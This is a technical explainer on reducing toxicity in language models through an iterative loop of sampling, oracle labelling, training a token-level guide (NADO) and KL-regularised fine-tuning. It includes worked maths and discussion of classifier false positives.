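# Reducing toxicity in language models by repeated sampling, regularisation and fine-tuning

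## Toxic text from language models and the three-step training loop

Detoxifying a language model means making it less likely to write insulting, hateful or otherwise abusive text. Some methods do this in rounds. In each round, a training program samples text from the model, labels the samples as acceptable or toxic, trains a small helper model on the labels, and then trains the main model further under a penalty computed with the helper. The next round starts with the updated model. The clearest published example is *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024).

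### How a language model writes, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The weather today is", a model might give "sunny" 0.30, "cold" 0.20 and "nice" 0.10, and spread the remaining 0.40 over thousands of other tokens. A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

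$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is everything the model wrote before it.

Because tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt gives different continuations on different runs. Sampling settings can limit which tokens can be drawn. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a common choice in toxicity research, keeps only the most probable tokens that together account for 90% of the probability. This removes the least likely tokens, but it doesn't remove an insult that is fairly likely in its context.

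The probabilities come from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets the weights using a huge body of text, and fine-tuning adjusts them further using a smaller, chosen one. For each token in the chosen text, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and shifts the weights to reduce it. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. So fine-tuning changes the probabilities themselves, while sampling settings only change how a program draws from them. Because the model uses the same weights in every context, fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset can also damage unrelated abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

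### Toxicity, and why harmless prompts can draw it out

Much of this research counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that people would probably quit the discussion, a definition taken from Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. Because the definition concerns a comment's effect on a conversation, it includes insults, threats and slurs but excludes dangerous medical advice that is politely worded. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments between 0 and 1. It will stop after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

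The standard evidence that harmless prompts can lead to toxic text comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They took about 100,000 sentences from English web pages, cut each in half and used the first half as a prompt. Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. For non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more for toxicity ranged from 0.44 to 0.60, depending on the model.

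Language models produce toxic text partly because they learn to predict training text that includes it. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic. Some prompts also make toxic continuations more likely. Many of the harmless-looking prompts that led every model tested to produce highly toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of".

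Sampling repeatedly from a prompt raises the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) drew one continuation per prompt from the smallest GPT-2 and found that about 4.2% of continuations from non-toxic prompts were toxic. If every prompt carried that same risk, 25 draws would yield at least one toxic text about 66% of the time. Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for GPT-2, which is consistent with some prompts being much riskier than others.

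These figures overstate the risk in ordinary use because Gehman and colleagues built the dataset by picking equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity. About half of the full sentences were toxic, but only about 22% of the prompts were, so at least a third of the "harmless" prompts must be the opening halves of toxic sentences.

Newer models do better on harmless prompts, mostly because of instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested open models of seven to eight billion parameters. On their rather loosely defined toxicity measure, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored about 21% on non-toxic prompts. The instruction-tuned versions of the Llama and Mistral models scored 3% and 5%, but they still scored 63% and 79% on toxic prompts.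 Similarly, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that four small instruction-tuned models gave toxic replies between 34% and 40% of the time on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful but without slurs. Toxic prompts are the harder problem, and the two simplest remedies have difficulty with them.

### Why filtering and steering fall short

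The first remedy is to remove toxic text from the training data. Meng and colleagues object that a model fine-tuned on clean text learns how to continue clean text. The data contains nothing like a toxic prompt, so fine-tuning gives the model no examples of how to continue one without toxicity, and it still responds as it did after pretraining. In their comparison, filtering the fine-tuning data barely changed the share of toxic outputs, from 23.0% to 21.9% for one model.

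Filtering the pretraining data reduces toxicity much more than filtering at the fine-tuning stage, but does not eliminate it. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tested this on models of about one billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. Their setup favoured filtering, because the classifier that removed toxic documents also scored the outputs, and they replaced the removed text with clean text. For toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 fell from 0.85 to 0.51 in one model and from 0.83 to 0.50 in another.

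Filtering may also make later detoxification harder. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The model with 10% forum text was more toxic at first, scoring 49.5 out of 100 on ToxiGen prompts against 41.4 for the clean model. After the same mild adjustment to both models' internal activity, the model trained with forum text scored 16.3 and the clean one 36.3. Their explanation is that a model needs enough toxic examples to represent toxicity separately from other concepts, and that an intervention can then suppress it without disturbing much else. The result suggests that removing toxic data doesn't always help, but it covers only one small model and one extreme source of toxic text, so it is weak grounds for adding such text on purpose.

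The second remedy is to steer the model while it generates. DExperts, a method from 2021, runs two extra models next to the main one: an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. At every step it multiplies the main model's probability for each token by a factor

$$\left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}}}{p_{\text{anti-expert}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Tokens that the expert favours become likelier, tokens that the anti-expert favours become rarer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This can work very well. In the replication by Surana and colleagues, none of the steered continuations of ordinary web prompts reached the toxicity threshold, and 98.5% stayed below it on ToxiGen prompts.

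Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the old behaviour returns whenever someone runs the model without the extra machinery. The machinery also slows generation. Surana and colleagues measured a rise from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds per text. Three models of equal size ought to take roughly three times as long as one, so part of that tenfold rise probably comes from the implementation. But leaving the weights unchanged also avoids the risk that retraining makes the model worse. Using a training loop means accepting that risk to get a model that is less toxic on its own.

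### KL divergence and regularisers

The loop needs a way to measure how far a model is from where it should be. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that a model's reply to some prompt is acceptable with probability $a$ and toxic with probability $1-a$, and that a second distribution has $b$ and $1-b$ instead. Then

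$$\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

If $a = b$, the result is zero. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.99$, it is about 0.144. Swapping them gives about 0.071, so the measure is not symmetric. This is because it weights each logarithm by how often the *first* distribution produces the outcome. The two distributions differ tenfold in how often they produce toxic replies, but the first calculation weights that difference by 0.1 and the second by only 0.01. If $b = 1$, so that the second distribution never produces toxic replies, $\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, b)$ is infinite while the swapped version is only 0.105. The direction therefore matters a lot when the aim is to forbid something.

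A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss that penalises something other than wrong predictions. In the loop it penalises the model for differing from a less toxic target distribution, written $q$:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss from above, and $p$ is the model in training. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is plain fine-tuning, and when it is very high, the model follows the target and learns little from the text.

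### One round of the loop

Each round starts from the current model, which is the language model at that point. The original model is the language model before the first round.

The training program first gives the current model a set of prompts, and the model writes a continuation for each. These are called on-policy samples because the current model wrote them, rather than an older model or a person. An oracle then labels each finished text $C = 1$ if it is acceptable and $C = 0$ if it is toxic. The oracle can be any procedure that returns such a label, and is usually a toxicity classifier with a cut-off. The model chooses one token at a time, but the label applies to the whole text, so it doesn't show where the text became toxic.

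The second step fills that gap with the guide, a smaller model that predicts the satisfaction probability, $R$, of an unfinished text. This is the probability that the oracle will accept the text once the current model has finished it. If the text so far is "My neighbour is a" and 90 out of 100 completions pass the oracle, $R$ is about 0.9. If the next token is "complete" and only 60 out of 100 completions pass from there, that token has lowered $R$ to about 0.6. Running a hundred completions from every point in every text would take far too much computation, so the program trains the guide on the labelled samples it already has.

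In the third step, the program uses the guide to estimate the target distribution $q$, which is the distribution closest to the current model that still meets the toxicity constraint. It does this by raising the current model's probability for tokens that keep $R$ high and lowering it for tokens that reduce $R$. The program then fine-tunes the model on the loss above, which pulls it towards $q$. On general text, such as encyclopedia articles, it can instead penalise distance from the original model to protect the model's general ability. Meng and colleagues call this penalty the preserving regulariser.

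After this step the guide is out of date, because it learned how texts turn out when the old model finishes them, and the new model finishes them differently. The next round therefore begins with fresh samples.

### Where the idea came from

The loop is older than large language models. In *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007) used very few labelled examples to train programs that pick out the fields of a citation or a rental advertisement. A model trained on 30 labelled citations wrongly put the first words of the title in the author field, along with the author's name. A rule that a new field can start only after a punctuation mark corrects this error. They had the model label a large pool of new examples with the help of such rules, retrained it on the result, and repeated this for five cycles. To limit drift, the unwanted change that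 builds up over rounds, they mixed one tenth of the original model's parameters back in after each cycle.

*Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) gave this kind of procedure a general mathematical form. Its running example is a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, under the constraint that a sentence should contain at least one verb on average. The paper defines the set of all distributions that satisfy the constraint and penalises the model by its KL divergence from the nearest member of that set. Training alternates between finding the nearest member and updating the model towards it. Ganchev and colleagues proved that no round makes the overall objective worse. The proof requires finding the nearest member exactly, which is possible for the small models they studied. With a large language model, the nearest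 member can only be estimated, so the guarantee does not apply.

*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) supplied the missing practical estimate for long texts. It introduced NADO, the guide described above, which was trained on samples from the model it was to steer. Earlier steering methods had often trained their helper models on separate labelled datasets, whose text can differ from what the main model writes. At this stage NADO steered the main model without changing it, and its tests included adding required keywords and making translations more formal. In 2024 Meng and colleagues moved NADO inside a training loop and applied it to toxicity. The loop's penalty comes from the 2010 framework and its guide from the 2022 method, while the repetition goes back at least to 2007.

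The published tests of this exact loop used research-scale models. The 2024 paper tested Llama-7B and Falcon-7B, open models with about seven billion parameters each, and scored the toxicity of 32-token continuations. These results don't show how the loop would behave on a much larger assistant that writes long answers and has already gone through other safety training.

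## Sampling from the current model and labelling the samples

For their main detoxification test in 2024, Meng and colleagues picked 50,000 prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts and, for a separate run, 50,000 from ToxiGen. They split each set into five groups of 10,000 and ran five rounds, using a new group in each. They used another 5,000 prompts from each dataset for evaluation.

### Samples and labels

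The current model continued each prompt for 32 tokens, or roughly 25 English words. The paper gives the number of samples per prompt only for two comparison methods, reinforcement learning and steering with NADO alone, which both used 32 samples. The loop probably did too, because it follows the labelling set-up of the NADO comparison. That would make 320,000 texts per round and 1.6 million over the whole run.

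Meng and colleagues sampled from the model's full probabilities, without nucleus sampling or any other restriction. Dropping the least likely tokens leaves the guide without training examples of how texts turn out after them, even though the regulariser later compares the model with the target distribution over the whole vocabulary.

The oracle for RealToxicityPrompts was the Perspective API, and any score above 0.1 counted as toxic. The oracle for ToxiGen was the classifier released with that dataset, which is built on RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text.

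Stopping every text after a fixed number of tokens causes some labelling errors. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that 20 tokens can be too little context to judge toxicity, and that stopping mid-word can leave what looks like an insult, such as "ass" from "assistant". They dropped the incomplete sentence at the end and used longer samples, and agreement between Perspective and human raters tended to rise with length. The loop's 32-token samples are probably still short enough to cause some of these errors.

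### What a threshold of 0.1 does

A threshold of 0.1 is much lower than the 0.5 that Gehman and colleagues used. Jigsaw's guidance to researchers, as copied in ModsysML's *Google*, a page of software integration notes, recommends 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering toxic text out of data, because low thresholds make bias more likely. When Welbl and colleagues scored the documents in C4, a large collection of English web pages, only 0.6% scored 0.5 or more, but about 43% scored above 0.1. The 43% figure doesn't apply directly to 32-token continuations, but it suggests that a threshold of 0.1 catches a lot of ordinary text.

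The low threshold of 0.1 kept toxic labels common, so the guide had plenty of examples with each label throughout. Before detoxification, Llama-7B's continuations of the evaluation prompts had an average Perspective score of 0.315. No score can exceed 1, so at least 24% of those continuations must have scored above 0.1. After five rounds the average was 0.259, which means at least 18% still scored above the threshold. The low threshold also catches mildly hostile remarks that a threshold of 0.5 would miss.

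With this threshold, a text scoring 0.11 gets the same label as one scoring 0.95, even though most readers would find the first harmless. Meng and colleagues note that the oracle could return any value between 0 and 1, which would preserve the difference, but they used binary labels for simplicity. They report no comparison of thresholds, so it's unclear how much of the measured improvement depends on the one they chose.

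The meaning of a Perspective threshold can also change over time. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, describes how Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. An update between rounds would change the constraint while the loop was running. After the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the labelling step exactly. An open-weight classifier with a pinned version avoids both problems, though it still needs a sensible threshold.

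### Getting enough samples of the rare kind

The guide needs examples of both acceptable and unacceptable text, but plain sampling may produce very few of one kind. The 2022 NADO paper by Meng and colleagues describes two solutions. Both sample from a different distribution and weight each sample's loss so that the guide still learns about the original distribution.

The first method raises the sampling temperature, $T$. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often. The program draws each text in proportion to $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ and multiplies its loss, $\ell(y)$, by $p(y \mid x)^{1-1/T}$:

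$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)^{1/T} \, p(y \mid x)^{1-1/T} \, \ell(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \, \ell(y)$$

The exponents add up to 1, so the expected loss is the same as with ordinary sampling. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. At $T = 2$ the program draws them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The rare token now appears 2.5 times as often, so each appearance should count 0.4 times as much.

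The formula leaves out the rescaling that makes the flattened probabilities add up to 1. For a single token, this omission changes every weight by the same factor, so it is harmless. But sampling programs rescale at every token by an amount that depends on the text so far, so the exact weight for a whole text is its ordinary probability divided by its probability under the flattened sampling.

Each sample's weight is the product of these ratios over its tokens, which limits how high the temperature can go. If all 32 tokens involved a choice like the one above, then at $T = 2$ the weights would vary so much that 320,000 samples would estimate an average about as precisely as 8,500 ordinary ones. At $T = 1.25$, they would be as precise as about 183,000 ordinary samples.

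The experimental evidence for the method is limited. Meng and colleagues tried it on translation into formal English, where the eight samples per sentence were usually identical. Raising $T$ to 1.25 improved BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 20.84 to 21.04, but lowered the formality score from 0.54 to 0.53. At $T = 1.67$ both scores were below those for ordinary sampling. A higher temperature also makes all unlikely text more common, including nonsense, so it is an inefficient way to find toxic text.

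Importance sampling is more targeted. The program takes a partly trained guide, uses it to steer the model, and draws samples from the steered distribution $\hat{q}$. Each sample's loss then gets the weight $p/\hat{q}$:

$$\sum_y \hat{q}(y \mid x) \, \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\hat{q}(y \mid x)} \, \ell(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \, \ell(y)$$

In the 2022 tests, acceptable text was rare because it had to contain a list of required keywords. One base model had learned the style of Yelp reviews but had no access to the keywords, and it covered only 5.4% of them. A warm-up, in which the guide trained only on acceptable examples, raised coverage to 75.4%, and full training with importance sampling raised it to 95.6%. But for a base model that had access to the keywords and already covered 91.2% of them, adding the warm-up lowered final coverage from 96.7% to 92.8%. The warm-up therefore seems worth using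 only when one kind of text is scarce.

In detoxification, toxic samples are the scarce ones, because they become rarer as the loop succeeds. A program could steer towards toxicity by multiplying the model's token probabilities by $1 - \hat{R}$, where $\hat{R}$ is the guide's current estimate of the satisfaction probability. If 1% of the model's texts are toxic and steering raises this to 50%, a toxic sample should get an average importance weight of 0.02 and a harmless one 1.98. The main danger is that a text the current model often writes but the steered model almost never does could get an enormous weight. Drawing half the samples from the current model and weighting against the mixture caps every weight at 2. The 2024 toxicity experiments used neither temperature nor importance sampling.

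### Weighting an existing corpus instead of sampling

Meng and colleagues also describe a shortcut that needs no sampling. The program labels texts from an existing corpus with the oracle and weights each text's loss by $p(y \mid x)$, the probability that the current model would have written it. This is attractive because scoring a text is much faster than generating one, the labels can be reused in every round, and a suitable corpus contains toxic text even if the model rarely produces it.

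They argue that the expected loss is the same as with sampling, provided that the corpus contains no repeated texts. This is wrong in general. Let $d(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the corpus supplies text $y$ after prompt $x$. The weighted loss then has the expected value

$$\sum_y d(y \mid x) \, p(y \mid x) \, \ell(y)$$

which contains an extra factor $d$. The correct weight is $p/d$, as in importance sampling. Weighting by $p$ alone gives the same answer only if $d$ is constant, so that the corpus covers all the texts the model might write evenly.

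A corpus without duplicates can still cover the continuations unevenly. Suppose a prompt has 100 polite continuations, each with probability 0.008 under the current model, and 100 insulting ones, each with probability 0.002, so the true satisfaction probability is 0.8. A corpus from an abusive forum contains 10 of the polite continuations and 90 of the insulting ones, each once. The polite texts get a total weight of $10 \times 0.008 = 0.08$ and the insulting ones $90 \times 0.002 = 0.18$, so the guide learns a satisfaction probability of $0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) \approx 0.31$.

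Weighting by $p$ would be exactly right if the corpus contained every possible text once, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{144}$ possible texts of 32 tokens, far too many for any corpus to contain. For text written by people, nobody knows $d$. A second language model trained on the corpus could estimate it, but would add another source of error.

The weights would be hard to work with even if coverage were perfectly uniform. If the model gives the tokens of one 32-token text a typical probability of 0.3 and those of another 0.2, the first text gets about 430,000 times the weight. A few predictable texts could then determine most of what the guide learns.

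This flaw doesn't affect the main detoxification results, because Meng and colleagues trained the guide on sampled texts for those experiments. But it means the shortcut can't simply replace sampling, especially when the corpus was chosen because it is rich in toxic text.

### Why toxic labels become less reliable as the loop succeeds

Suppose that the oracle catches 90% of the truly toxic texts (its recall) and wrongly labels 5% of the harmless ones as toxic (its false-positive rate). These rates are illustrative, and the real false-positive rate may be higher at a threshold of 0.1. The table shows what happens in 10,000 samples as toxic text becomes rarer.

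| Truly toxic texts | Correctly labelled toxic | Harmless but labelled toxic | Share of toxic labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one in five) | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 500 (one in twenty) | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The oracle is equally good in every row, but its "toxic" labels become less reliable because there are fewer toxic texts to find and more harmless ones to mislabel. Its "acceptable" labels become slightly more reliable, and overall accuracy rises from 94% to 95%, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the problem.

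Welbl and colleagues found this pattern with human raters. They detoxified a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering its training data, filtering its outputs and steering it, separately and in combination. Of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false positives.

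The mistakes also clustered around particular words. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The guide learns to avoid such words, and further rounds can reinforce the error. False positives spread evenly over harmless text would have little effect on which tokens the guide favours, because they would lower its estimates by about the same amount everywhere.

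With the published loop, the share of outputs labelled toxic on ToxiGen fell from 23.0% to 11.0%, still far from the bottom row of the table. At that rate, a round of 320,000 samples still produced tens of thousands of toxic labels. The problem would be much worse for a loop that reduced toxicity further or started from a modern instruction-tuned model.

### Harder prompts, higher thresholds and human labels

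Harder prompts, such as toxic ones, raise the share of toxic text among the samples. In tests by Welbl and colleagues, the model with the most heavily filtered training data produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 41% of toxic prompts, compared with 17% of non-toxic ones. Adding an output filter reduced these figures to 8% and 1%, so toxic prompts remain a better source of toxic samples even after strong detoxification. Using them requires no correcting weights, because the satisfaction probability is defined separately for each prompt. But it doesn't improve the labels on samples from ordinary prompts, where a harmless sentence about a minority group can still be labelled toxic.

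Importance sampling supplies more toxic examples but doesn't solve the label problem. If half the samples were toxic, about 95% of the "toxic" labels would be correct. But the importance weights count each true positive as 0.02 and each false positive as 1.98, so correct labels again make up only 15% of the total weight of the "toxic" labels.

A higher threshold reduces false positives but also lowers recall. If it cut the false-positive rate in the example from 5% to 0.5% and recall from 90% to 60%, then 55% of toxic labels would be right when one text in a hundred is toxic, but the classifier would miss 40 of the 100 toxic texts instead of 10. The threshold needed depends on what the scores mean, and the sources disagree about that. Welbl and colleagues treat a Perspective score as a calibrated probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the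 scores on data that was half toxic. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in such data, the same evidence implies a chance of about 69% where one text in five is toxic, and only 8% where one in a hundred is. In the last case, a text would need a score of 0.99 to be as likely toxic as not. The finding that most texts above 0.75 were false positives after strong detoxification fits Hartmann and colleagues' account better, and it suggests that raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 would not be enough late in a successful loop.

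Human raters can check the toxic labels, and would only need to read the texts labelled toxic. In the last row of the table, they would review 585 texts to find the 90 that are actually toxic. At 320,000 samples per round, that becomes about 18,700 texts, or 56,000 judgements if three raters read each one. Human labels are noisy too. Agreement among Welbl and colleagues' raters was about 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

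A cheaper option is to have people label a small sample and use it to estimate the oracle's error rates. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this approach to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. The measured rate $m$ depends on the true rate $t$ as follows:

$$m = \text{FPR} + (\text{recall} - \text{FPR}) \, t$$

FPR is the false-positive rate. With the error rates from the example, the measured fall from 23.0% to 11.0% on ToxiGen would correspond to a true fall from about 21% to 7%, and the share of toxic labels that are correct would fall from 83% to 58%. A developer could use such estimates to decide when the labels have become too unreliable for another round, but not to identify which individual labels are wrong.

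The estimates become unreliable when toxic text is rare. Feng and colleagues tested samples of 25 to 100 human labels on Jigsaw's comment data and found that the estimated error rates were right on average and varied less as the sample grew. But even with 100 harmless texts, a false-positive rate of 5% would have an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points, twice the true toxicity rate in the last row of the table. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.2 points would take about 12,000 labels. Recall is even harder to estimate, since 100 random texts would contain only about one toxic example. Welbl and colleagues dealt with a similar shortage by giving raters extra high-scoring texts and weighting the results to compensate. In a training loop, developers would have to re-estimate the error rates as the model changes, because the false-positive rate depends on which harmless texts the current model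 writes.

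## Training the guide that predicts toxicity token by token

The oracle labels finished texts, but fine-tuning needs a target probability for every next token. The formula for the target distribution $q$ gives these probabilities, and its only unknown is the satisfaction probability $R$, which the guide estimates.

### The closest distribution that meets the constraint

The constraint requires that, for every prompt $x$, a text drawn from $q$ is acceptable with a probability of at least $\delta$:

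$$Q = \{\, q : \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(y \mid x)}[C(x,y)] \ge \delta \ \text{ for every } x \,\}$$

Because $C$ is either 1 or 0, its expected value is the share of acceptable texts. A hard constraint sets $\delta = 1$ and allows no toxic text, while a soft constraint sets a lower value and allows some. The target is the distribution $q$ in $Q$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, where $p$ is the current model.

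Under a hard constraint, one way to build $q$ is to delete every toxic text from $p$ and scale up the rest:

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, C(x,y)}{R(x)}$$

$R(x)$ is the total probability of all acceptable texts, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To see that no other permitted distribution is closer, take any $q$ that produces only acceptable texts. For those texts $p = R(x)\, q^*$, so

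$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q \ln \frac{q}{R(x)\, q^*} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) + \ln \frac{1}{R(x)}$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$ is zero only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the solution. It keeps the acceptable texts in their original proportions, so if the current model writes one polite reply twice as often as another, the target does too.

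Suppose the prompt is "Our new manager is" and only three tokens can follow: "friendly" with probability 0.5, "strict" with 0.3 and "useless" with 0.2. When the current model finishes the text, the oracle accepts 98% of the texts that continue with "friendly", 90% with "strict" and 10% with "useless". Then

$$R(x) = 0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

The target's KL divergence from the current model is $\ln(1/0.78) = 0.248$ nats. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms.

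The 2022 NADO paper by Meng and colleagues gives the quantity to minimise in the opposite order, as $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. Under a hard constraint, this is infinite if the current model can produce any toxic text. Their solution is still correct because it minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, the order that Ganchev and colleagues used in 2010 and Meng and colleagues printed in 2024.

### From whole texts to single tokens

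A program can't list every possible text, so it needs the target one token at a time:

$$q^*(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \frac{R(x, y_{\le i})}{R(x, y_{<i})}\; p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The numerator is the satisfaction probability after the new token, and the denominator is the probability before it. When these factors are multiplied over a whole text, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the last numerator and the first denominator. The last numerator is $C(x,y)$, because a finished text is either acceptable or not, and the first denominator is $R(x)$. The product is therefore the whole-text formula. Meng and colleagues also prove that no other set of token probabilities gives the same distribution over texts.

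The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so $q^*$ is proportional to $p$ times $R$. In the example, "friendly" gets $0.49/0.78$, "strict" gets $0.27/0.78$ and "useless" gets $0.02/0.78$.

| Next token | Current model, $p$ | $R$ after the token | Target for $\delta = 1$ | Target for $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.500 | 0.98 | 0.628 | 0.570 |
| strict | 0.300 | 0.90 | 0.346 | 0.325 |
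| useless | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.105 |

A token gains probability if its $R$ is above the average of 0.78, so "strict" becomes more likely even though one in ten of its continuations is toxic. "Useless" stays possible because a text such as "useless at golf but kind to everyone" would be acceptable. If the program adjusted only this token and let the current model finish the text, 93% of texts would be acceptable. To meet the hard constraint, the program must make the same adjustment at every later token, which removes the other 7%.

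Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call this quantity the optimal twist function in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Researchers in reinforcement learning and reasoning call it a value function.

### Allowing some toxic text

With a soft constraint, the target multiplies the probability of every acceptable text by one factor and that of every toxic text by another:

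$$\alpha = \frac{\delta}{R(x)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1-\delta}{1-R(x)}$$

This moves the total probability of acceptable texts from $R(x)$ to $\delta$ without changing the proportions within either group. Token by token, the target becomes

$$q^*(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\,\big[\alpha R(x, y_{\le i}) + \beta\,(1 - R(x, y_{\le i}))\big]$$

Meng and colleagues write the bracket as $(\delta - R(x))\,R(x, y_{\le i}) + (1-\delta)\,R(x)$, which differs only by a constant. With $\delta = 0.9$, the brackets for the three tokens are 0.1956, 0.186 and 0.09. Multiplying each by $p$ and rescaling gives the last column of the table.

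The soft target is 0.050 nats from the current model, and the hard target is 0.248 nats from it. Raising acceptance from 78% to 90% therefore takes about a fifth of the change needed to reach the hard target, and removing the 10% of texts that are still toxic takes the rest.

The solution is a special case of a general result by Ganchev and colleagues, who show that the closest distribution is unique and proportional to $p$ times an exponential of the constrained quantity. Here that means $q \propto p\, e^{\eta C}$, where $e^{\eta} = \alpha/\beta$ is about 2.5 in the example. The probability of acceptable texts relative to toxic ones is multiplied by this factor. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the factor grows without limit and the solution approaches that of the hard constraint.

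The 2022 version of the soft constraint requires the share of acceptable texts to *equal* a chosen level, $\delta$. If 99% of a prompt's continuations were already acceptable, setting $\delta = 0.9$ would raise the toxic share from 1% to 10%. The 2024 version requires *at least* $\delta$ and leaves the model unchanged if it already complies. Meng and colleagues set $\delta = 1$ in all their toxicity experiments, so those results don't show whether a softer target would have preserved more of the model's general ability.

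### Learning from labels on finished texts

To train the guide, the program takes each labelled text and gives every unfinished version of it the label of the finished text. A 32-token continuation supplies 33 training examples, from the bare prompt to the complete text. The loss is the cross-entropy, which penalises the guide for giving a low probability to the label that actually occurred:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{i=0}^{L} \Big[ C \ln \hat{R}(x, y_{\le i}) + (1-C) \ln\!\big(1 - \hat{R}(x, y_{\le i})\big) \Big]$$

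$\hat{R}$ is the guide's estimate and $L$ is the number of tokens.

Many of these labels look wrong on their own. If a text begins "Our new manager is friendly" and turns abusive 20 tokens later, the harmless opening gets a toxic label. But 98% of the texts with that opening get an acceptable one. For an opening whose true satisfaction probability is $R$, a prediction of $r$ has the expected loss

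$$-R \ln r - (1-R) \ln (1-r)$$

The slope of the expected loss with respect to the prediction $r$ is $-R/r + (1-R)/(1-r)$, which is zero only when $r$ equals the satisfaction probability $R$. Minimising the loss therefore recovers this probability, given enough samples and a flexible enough network, even though no single label contains it.

The minimum expected loss is above zero because the guide can't be certain how the text will end. After "Our new manager is", the correct prediction of 0.78 gives an expected loss of 0.527, compared with 0.589 for a prediction of 0.9. A high loss therefore doesn't mean that the guide is bad. To be useful for the target, the guide has to distinguish between the possible next tokens. If it predicted 0.78 after all three tokens, it would be right on average, but the target would equal the current model. The guide's expected loss after the next token would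 stay at 0.527, while correct predictions for the three tokens would reduce it to 0.212.

In practice, most openings longer than a few tokens occur only once in the samples, so the guide has to generalise from similar openings. The argument above doesn't guarantee that it does this well. The guide in the toxicity experiments was fairly large, with nearly 2 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues gave it the same design as Llama-7B but with 8 layers instead of 32.

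NADO adds another term to the loss. By definition, the satisfaction probability before a token is the average of the probabilities after it:

$$\sum_{y_i} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\, R(x, y_{\le i}) = R(x, y_{<i})$$

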